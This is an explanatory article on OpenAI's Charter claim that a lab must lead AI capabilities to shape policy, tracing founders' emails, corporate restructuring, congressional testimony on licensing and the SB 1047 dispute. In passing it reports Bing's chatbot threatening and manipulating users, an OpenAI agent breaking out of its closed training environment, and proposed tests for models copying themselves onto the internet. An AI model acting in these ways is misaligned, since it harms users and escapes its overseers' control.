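# OpenAI's charter argument that a lab must be at the cutting edge to shape AI policy

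## What does the OpenAI Charter claim, and where did the claim come from?

In April 2018, OpenAI, the American AI company that makes ChatGPT, published a short statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. In one sentence of it, OpenAI claimed that it has to work at the forefront of AI to do much about AI's effects on society. A cruder, popular version of the idea is that only those who build AI get to shape the rules for it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory with roughly a hundred staff at most. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had launched it in December 2015.

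The OpenAI Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whether it builds AGI itself or helps others to. The Charter sets out OpenAI's commitments under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's good, and says that its primary duty is to humanity. Under "Long-term safety", it commits to safety research and promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first (the stop-and-assist clause). Under "Cooperative orientation", it promises to work with other research and policy institutions.

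The claim appears under the charter's remaining heading, "Technical leadership". The charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be "effective at addressing AGI's impact on society", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

The Charter's claim can be read in at least three ways. The strongest reading is that advocacy without a lab achieves nothing. A narrower one is that OpenAI in particular could not do its job without being at the cutting edge. The most modest is that a lab adds something to what advocacy can do. The wording supports the two weaker readings but not the strongest. The subject of "must" is OpenAI, and "alone" and "insufficient" imply that advocacy falls short, not that it is worthless. OpenAI also promises to cooperate with policy institutions, which would be odd if it thought they were useless.

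However, OpenAI gives no reason why it should need a lab when others might not. If the reason is general, such as officials listening only to people who build AI, it applies to everyone, and the narrow claim comes closer to the bold one. The Charter's sentence also covers more than policy. AGI's impact on society depends partly on what a company does with its own models, with no legislator involved. Having a lab is necessary for that almost by definition, because an organization without one has no models of its own to release carefully.

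### The founders' emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's blog posts. The record is partial, since both sides were fighting a case, but it gives a fair idea of where the sentence came from.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and said the project would obviously comply with or "aggressively support all regulation". Altman was not yet making the Charter's argument, because his reason for building AI was to influence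 who got there first, and he mentioned regulation only as something the lab would support.

The link between the two appears a month later. Altman and Musk had been considering a letter on regulation. In an email of 24 June, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court record, Altman proposed holding the letter back until the lab was under way. He could then release it with a message saying, roughly, that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needs. Musk agreed to all of it. Altman did not explain why waiting was better. The likeliest reason is that a call for rules carries more weight from people who are building AI. A less kind reading is that the plan postponed a call for regulation until he and Musk had a stake in what the rules would be. The email fits either reading.

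The demand for technical leadership had a different origin, which did not involve policy advice. In July 2017 Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk and Brockman that to be in the business of building safe AGI, the lab needed to have the best AI results every year and to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created.

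Brockman brought the two strands together on 31 January 2018, in a reply to Musk, who had just written that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. The reply, published by OpenAI (2024), asked for a major expansion, with custom hardware and a massive data centre, but also said, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, Brockman wrote, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and refuse to endanger the world to win a close race. It should also offer governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because OpenAI often heard that they mistrusted companies' recommendations. Brockman was counting on OpenAI both being good at AI and not being a company, and he tied the second of these to its role in advising government.

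Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, about six weeks after Musk had left the board. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. OpenAI then published the cutting-edge sentence unchanged, though it made small edits elsewhere, such as dropping "creative" from its description of the work that AGI would have to do better than people. Musk had no objection, but his reply is weak evidence that he or anyone else had tested the argument.

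### What has to be true

The case for building a lab to shape AI's effects requires four premises, though OpenAI did not set them out this way.

1. Building frontier AI, meaning models among the most capable in the world, brings influence.
2. People outside the frontier labs cannot get as much of it.
3. The lab will use its influence for the public.
4. The gain outweighs the harm of adding a competitor to the race.

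A leading lab could gain influence in several ways. Officials may give it more access, and it knows things about its systems that outsiders have to guess at. Other companies may copy its practices, and it controls when and on what terms its own models are released. One way to test the argument is to look at how lawmakers treated OpenAI once its models were famous, most obviously when Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023. It also matters whether they then did anything OpenAI asked, because a change in the law is stronger evidence of influence than an invitation to speak.

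Testing whether outsiders can match a frontier lab's influence on AI policy requires looking for laws, institutions and standards that people without such a lab brought about, and explaining what those people lacked. A single clear success would disprove the claim that only a frontier lab can shape policy, but it would not show that having a lab adds nothing.

The premise about public benefit is separate from the other two, because a company can have enormous influence and use it for itself. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence for the public. Altman's June 2015 plan had relied on five people, including himself and Musk, to decide what was good for the world in unclear cases. The test is to compare what OpenAI said it wanted with what it did when a binding rule was proposed, as with SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that it opposed in 2024.

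The remaining issue is the race. The premise can't be tested cleanly, because nobody can rerun the last decade without OpenAI. But we can check whether OpenAI kept its safeguards against a race, and whether the race happened anyway.

### The price of staying at the frontier

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that developers close to AGI might race each other and leave too little time for safety work, and it offered the stop-and-assist clause as the remedy. It planned to work out the details case by case, with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It did not say who would judge whether a rival was close enough or shared the right values.

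Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that working at the cutting edge was "unfortunately expensive". He put the 2016 operating expenses of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at around $250 million before computing costs. He also thought that a lab that kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete might make matters worse, because Google could copy every advance at scale. On that view, the Charter's "must" is literal, and a lab has to keep raising money for as long as the race lasts.

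In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in the draft announcement, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that it had failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit and expected to need many billions of dollars. It also strengthened the stop-and-assist clause by saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

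Microsoft invested in OpenAI later in 2019. Dario Amodei, then a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, gave an account of the deal that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on their article, quotes it at length. Amodei says he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the stop-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

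Amodei's account calls for some caution because he left in 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. The summary by the newsletter Tech Brew draws on the same article, so it doesn't independently confirm his account. A veto over mergers also would not strictly have cancelled the clause, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging. But OpenAI had publicly described a merger as the form this help would take three months earlier, and if Amodei is right, an investor with no duty to humanity could now forbid it.

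OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it completed a recapitalisation, a change in ownership that replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees and other investors with 47%. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the nonprofit stays in control and gains a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, with a stake then worth about $130 billion.

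The evidence that OpenAI has lost its public purpose is mixed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, says the Foundation gave up 74% control, but that figure refers to equity, and the Foundation still appoints the company's whole board. Gioino also found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, though the new wording is close to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which did not contain the word either. In the same filing, OpenAI also stopped describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a deletion that matters more here.

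Brockman had wanted OpenAI to advise governments as something other than a company, and that was a good part of his moral high ground. A business with tens of billions of dollars from investors cannot easily do that. The nonprofit's formal control partly addresses the problem, but it is unclear how much that control matters in practice. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted substantially from its original commitments. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. In June 2026 OpenAI was filing to sell shares to the public, according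 to ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman's current plans for 'phase 3' of OpenAI?* (2026).

A race to build AGI also followed. Altman's original defence still has some force here, since one more competitor changes less than it seems if Google was going to build AGI regardless. But two of the companies OpenAI now races against came from its own early ranks. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. They might have set up rival labs anyway, but their link to OpenAI is at least awkward for the argument.

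By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The comments published with it included some from Sutskever and John Schulman, both co-founders of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development. They worked at the cutting edge but did not think that being there was enough. None of this proves that OpenAI's entry did more harm than good, but it does mean that the fourth premise now depends on the size of the benefits, because the safeguards meant to keep the harm small have mostly weakened or gone untested.

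### The principles of 2026

OpenAI no longer makes the argument in its old form. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, lists five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves out the cutting-edge sentence and also the stop-and-assist clause, an omission that Euronews (2026) reported. In place of the clause, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but it is also much vaguer, with no trigger and no commitment to stop competing.

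Altman also wrote in 2026 that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and that AI labs should not be the only ones to make the key decisions about AI. This is reasonably consistent with the Charter, though it may look like a retreat, because OpenAI's 2018 claim was that advocacy without a lab was insufficient, not that a lab was enough by itself. It is not clear why the older sentence disappeared, but OpenAI may have dropped it because a company plainly on the cutting edge has less need to explain why it must be there.

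In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the guide to how it engages in public policy. Its tone on rivalry has also shifted. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also wrote that, commercially, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with its promise to stop competing unchanged.

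## What did OpenAI ask of Congress, and what came of it?

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before the US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He proposed requiring companies like his to get a licence for their most powerful models. The Charter's argument depends on frontier AI work bringing influence, and this hearing is a good place to look for that influence because Altman had a famous product, a friendly audience and a specific request.

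### The hearing of May 2023

The subcommittee invited Altman largely because of OpenAI's product. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, said he wanted Altman there because Altman had been constructive about AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Some senators had already met Altman in private. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said OpenAI had discussed AI with the president and vice president earlier that month.

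Altman's written request was fairly cautious. He suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, with incentives for companies that complied. Registration is much weaker than licensing, since a company that registers a model may only have to tell the government about it.

In the room he went further. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's answer, in the transcript that forms part of dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), had three parts:

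1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Most of the licensing procedure follows from Altman's answers, though he did not lay it out. The agency would first set a threshold above which a model needed a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A company with a model above the threshold would apply for a licence, put the model through the tests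 and let the auditors check the results. If the model passed, the company could release it. Altman told Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should clearly be able to withdraw the licence if the company later broke the rules.

Altman wanted licences for development as well as release, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it. So the agency would probably have to use compute, or a forecast of the model's abilities, to decide who needed permission to train, and then measure those abilities before release. Altman accepted that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improved.

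He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems on the way to AGI, not the models of 2023, and that he was not sure how long those systems would take. That made the licence easier for OpenAI to propose, because its best model, GPT-4, was already on sale and would have stayed on sale. When Hawley raised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, Altman disagreed, saying that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed-length pause.

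### What Altman's position added

The senators were impressed. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Graham compared an AI licence to the one a company needs to build a nuclear power plant. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

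But Gary Marcus, a witness without a frontier lab, also proposed much of what Altman did. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded two AI companies, neither on the scale of OpenAI. He asked for public money for safety research, a monitoring agency that could recall products, and a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. He had already argued in The Economist for an international AI agency. The idea of a regulator was not new to the Senate either, since Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before.

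IBM is a large technology company, but it did not win the senators over. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, argued for rules on risky uses of AI instead of a new agency to regulate it. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think an agency was unnecessary, and she softened her position when Senator Cory Booker questioned her later.

Altman mostly added credibility. A professor who warns about AI may be exaggerating, but the head of the leading company has an obvious reason to play down the dangers, so people notice when he warns about them. He probably hoped for this effect when he proposed delaying the 2015 letter on regulation.

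Altman also knew more about his models than anyone else in the room. He could describe the six months of testing before GPT-4's release. But part of that advantage came from OpenAI's secrecy. Marcus pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what data it had used to train GPT-4. He wanted independent scientists to have access so that senators would not have to take a company's word.

### The capture objection

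A familiar problem with licensing is that established companies can usually afford it and newcomers often can't. Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency, and Marcus named regulatory capture, where rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He described a system that looks strict but changes little, and that burdens small companies so much that only big ones can cope. Hawley thought agencies usually ended up this way and preferred to let people sue AI companies that harmed them. Marcus replied that lawsuits would be too slow for many of the problems.

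Regulatory capture can happen without bad faith. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that AI companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. A government without that expertise has to get it from somewhere, and Kennedy's question to Altman suggests it might look first to the AI companies.

Altman pointed to the threshold in reply, telling Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. That answer is reasonable for companies that mean to stay small, but less convincing for those that want to catch up, which must cross the threshold to compete and are the ones OpenAI has most reason to fear. A fixed threshold based on abilities would also cover more developers every year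 as powerful models became cheaper to train.

But Altman told Booker that very few companies could afford to train frontier models, so a licence might have added little to the barrier that cost already created. An agency that could take away OpenAI's licence would also have been a real danger to the company. The objection is a good reason to design a licence carefully, but it does not show that Altman was insincere in asking for one.

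### From licensing to "does not slow us down"

Congress did not create the agency. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent body, which is about as close as the Senate came to Altman's proposal. Two years later they introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems without taking part in a federal testing programme. Neither became law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026.

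The White House did somewhat more than Congress. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above a very high compute threshold. This requirement resembled the registration in Altman's written testimony, but it gave nobody the power to block a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

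By then OpenAI had also opposed a binding state bill, California's SB 1047. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. He asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". When the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed prior-approval system like the European Union's, Altman said it would be disastrous.

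Altman's answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier support for licensing, because a licence is a form of prior approval. In 2023 he had said licensing would be needed as models became more powerful. By 2025 they were much more powerful, so by his own reasoning the case for a licence should have been stronger. However, Cruz worded his question in a way that invited that answer, and a person can support a narrow licence while opposing heavy-handed approval of AI in general.

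It is hard to judge the charter's premise about influence from the failure of licensing. Altman clearly had access to Congress, but he did not get the law he asked for. That may have had more to do with Congress than with OpenAI, since Congress had also failed to pass privacy and social media laws that several of the same senators wanted. Within two years Altman was arguing against prior approval, so we can't easily know how much influence he would have had if he had kept asking.

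### The proposals of 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a much more detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in which it asked Congress to build a federal framework on the safety laws that several states had begun to pass. Large developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for an independent audit every year. Once in place, the federal framework would preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks.

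OpenAI's proposal centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had built up enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

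The 2026 plan keeps the standards and audits from Altman's 2023 answer but drops the licence. The company, rather than the agency, would now make the final decision about a dangerous model, although it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security + Technology, an American think tank. Khan found that OpenAI had specified the structural parts, especially preemption, far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessing bodies. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", for example, although several of the duties depend on it. Khan's main worry is that Congress could pass preemption quickly, while the tests and assessors would take years to build, and in between there might be no state law and no working federal system.

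OpenAI has a partial answer, since it asked for preemption only with a comprehensive framework in place. But a framework can become law long before anyone is able to run it, and the blueprint doesn't make preemption wait until CAISI can do its job. A firmer option was available, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic proposed it eight days later. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

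Altman met congressional leaders the week OpenAI published the blueprint. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). OpenAI may have shaped the draft, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), and said that Congress should act before it adjourned. The blueprint's evaluations and audits were already compulsory, but the urgency was new, as was the call for shared standards on when development should slow down or stop. Lehane also expected OpenAI to support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently. On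 regulatory capture, he repeated Altman's earlier answer that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced labs. He did not say whether the government should be able to block a model.

On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a bill with this power, a duty of care for AI companies and preemption of state laws. By the end of the month, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz, who was now trying to agree a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement yet. Any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. News From The States, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly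 pass before the election was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence that relied less on Congress, because AI labs would agree on them among themselves. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

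This proposal is close to the 2023 licence without the agency. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Competitors can easily break a promise that lacks those details, and Altman and Brockman argued that cautious labs need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind.

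### Why did the position change?

OpenAI's own explanation is that the technology changed. Lehane wrote that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led the company to reconsider and endorse some California bills it had not backed before. He made a similar case for federal rules, citing OpenAI's new model Astra and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

Critics attribute OpenAI's changing requests to politics and commercial interest. They say it asked for licensing when senators favoured the idea and GPT-4 was already on the market. They say it then wanted light regulation when Republicans controlled Washington and talked about beating China, and returned to asking for federal rules once states were passing their own.

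The capability explanation fits 2026 reasonably well but 2025 badly. If more powerful models call for stricter rules, OpenAI's requests should have become stricter each time. Instead, OpenAI first asked for licensing, then warned against prior approval, then asked for compulsory tests that can't stop a release. The political explanation fits all three dates, but it is flexible enough to fit almost any set of requests.

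Some details of 2026 also don't fit well with the view that OpenAI only wanted to please the president. Trump still opposed regulation when Lehane wrote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). OpenAI had already disagreed with the White House in June, when it wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models, a job the administration had given to the National Security Agency, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI also says, as Constantin reported, that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. If so, OpenAI was acting on its concern.

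However, Anthropic was building models at the same frontier and still asked for the government to have the power to block them, so capabilities alone don't determine what a lab will ask for. Most likely, the jump in capabilities explains OpenAI's urgency, and the company's commercial interest explains why the rules it sought included preemption but not a licence.

Internal documents would do most to settle whether OpenAI was responding to rising capabilities, as it says, or to the mood in Congress. Its account would be much more credible if staff were arguing for mandatory rules on the strength of test results before that mood changed. Without such documents, the test is how OpenAI responds to a bill that goes against its interests, as the Senate draft may. Self-interest would not easily explain support for the power to block models, or for a version without preemption, but it would explain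 lobbying to keep the preemption and remove the blocking power. It would also help to see what OpenAI asks for if the mood in Congress changes again. Capabilities will presumably keep rising, so a company that was really responding to them would have no reason to go back to asking for rules that don't slow it down.

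## Why did OpenAI oppose California's SB 1047, and what did two former employees reply?

OpenAI had already opposed one binding safety bill, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and by late August it was close to passing. Two researchers who had left OpenAI, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in an open letter that the company's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. The dispute tests the premise that a lab will use its influence for the public's benefit.

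### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 was aimed at very few companies. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

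The harms the bill covered were also extreme. A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms counted if they were comparably severe.

A developer's duties followed the life of a model:

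1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.
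2. Before release, it had to carry out the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

Developers could not stop employees from reporting concerns about critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits came to about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a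 company to stop. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve a state agency's rules under the law, including updates to the compute threshold.

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, which supported the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. Developers would have assessed their own models and released them without asking anyone's permission, which is much less than Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

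### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon mainly argued that frontier AI mattered so much to national security and American competitiveness that regulation had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Federal agencies know far more about chemical and biological weapons than a state attorney general's office does, and Kwon thought the country would be less well protected if states competed with those agencies for scarce experts.

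He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. In his view, states could still deal with issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Finally, Kwon argued that the federal government was already acting. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order, the voluntary commitments and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" in Congress. But he described the three bills he said OpenAI supported as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources and teaching people about AI, none of which would have required anything of OpenAI.

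Wiener replied the same day that Kwon had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right, though Kwon did object to the bill's provisions for the Attorney General and the new board to enforce the safety protocols. He did not criticise the tests, the 72-hour deadline or the size of the penalties, and he supported the bill's focus on developing and releasing frontier AI safely.

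Kwon's objection was hard to negotiate over because Wiener could amend details such as deadlines, but he couldn't make a state bill federal. The bill already partly addressed the concern. It would have yielded to any federal law that preempted it, and it would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. Kwon mentioned several months of engagement with Wiener's staff, so OpenAI may have raised more detailed objections in private.

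### Two former employees answer

Saunders had worked on Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. That September, Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that the team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI as a governance researcher from 2022 to April 2024.

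Their letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature is dated 23 August. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They gave several reasons for the public to share their distrust:

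- OpenAI had demanded that departing staff give up the right to criticise it, or lose vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars.
- GPT-4 had gone into use in India too early, against OpenAI's internal safety procedures.
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- OpenAI had claimed strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.
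- Prominent safety researchers had left, including co-founders.

The equity threat has the best support. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, described it in a letter to Altman. The claim about the India incident may not have a source independent of the former employees. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), a copy of their letter dated a day earlier, links that claim to a New York Times article about warnings from OpenAI insiders.

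The incidents are better evidence about OpenAI than about the bill. A chatbot threatening its users falls far short of a critical harm, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted that none of the incidents had been catastrophic, but they attributed this to how weak the models were at the time, not to the companies' safety processes.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024) that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter instead of answering the former employees point by point.

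### How the disputes turned out

Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts that Kwon had listed "woefully inadequate" because they did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Those efforts became weaker five months after Kwon's letter, when President Trump revoked the executive order, as he reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28*. Kwon could not have known who would win the election, but any president can revoke a predecessor's order, so the order was never a safe substitute for a law.

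The former employees also wrote that California could not wait for Congress, which could always override the state with a later law. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was more hopeful about Congress. She welcomed the eventual veto, saying that Congress and the administration "are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Two years later, Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law, so Saunders and Kokotajlo were right not to wait for one.

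The former employees' argument about voluntary commitments was less careful. They said AI companies had already largely agreed to what SB 1047 required, and that the main difference was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping their promises. This is fair for the safety protocols, which resembled OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. But SB 1047 would also have added state-regulated audits, penalties and a 72-hour reporting deadline. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still not want the Attorney General to enforce them.

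Still, enforcement matters if a company breaks its word, because breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. California now has a law of this kind, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The following month, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken it when releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

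Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of scare tactics for its warning about companies leaving California. They recalled that it had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and not carried it out. Wiener called the warning a "tired argument", as Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based. Moving the head office would not have helped a company much in avoiding the bill, though it could have withheld a model from the state, which Lofgren had also warned about. Because of the veto, nobody can test Kwon's prediction directly. SB 53 did not stop OpenAI from releasing its models, but it is a narrower law, centred on transparency, so this is only modest evidence against him.

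Kwon was arguably more right about the patchwork of state laws, since several states later wrote their own AI safety laws. But by June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to base a federal framework on those laws, so they were not only an obstacle.

### Could OpenAI want regulation and still oppose the bill?

Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused Altman of repeatedly calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was "on the table". They cited his Senate testimony and a 2015 email to Musk about supporting all regulation. The email is poor evidence, because Altman wrote it privately about a lab that did not yet exist. The testimony is better evidence, but in it he asked for a federal agency, and SB 1047 was a state bill.

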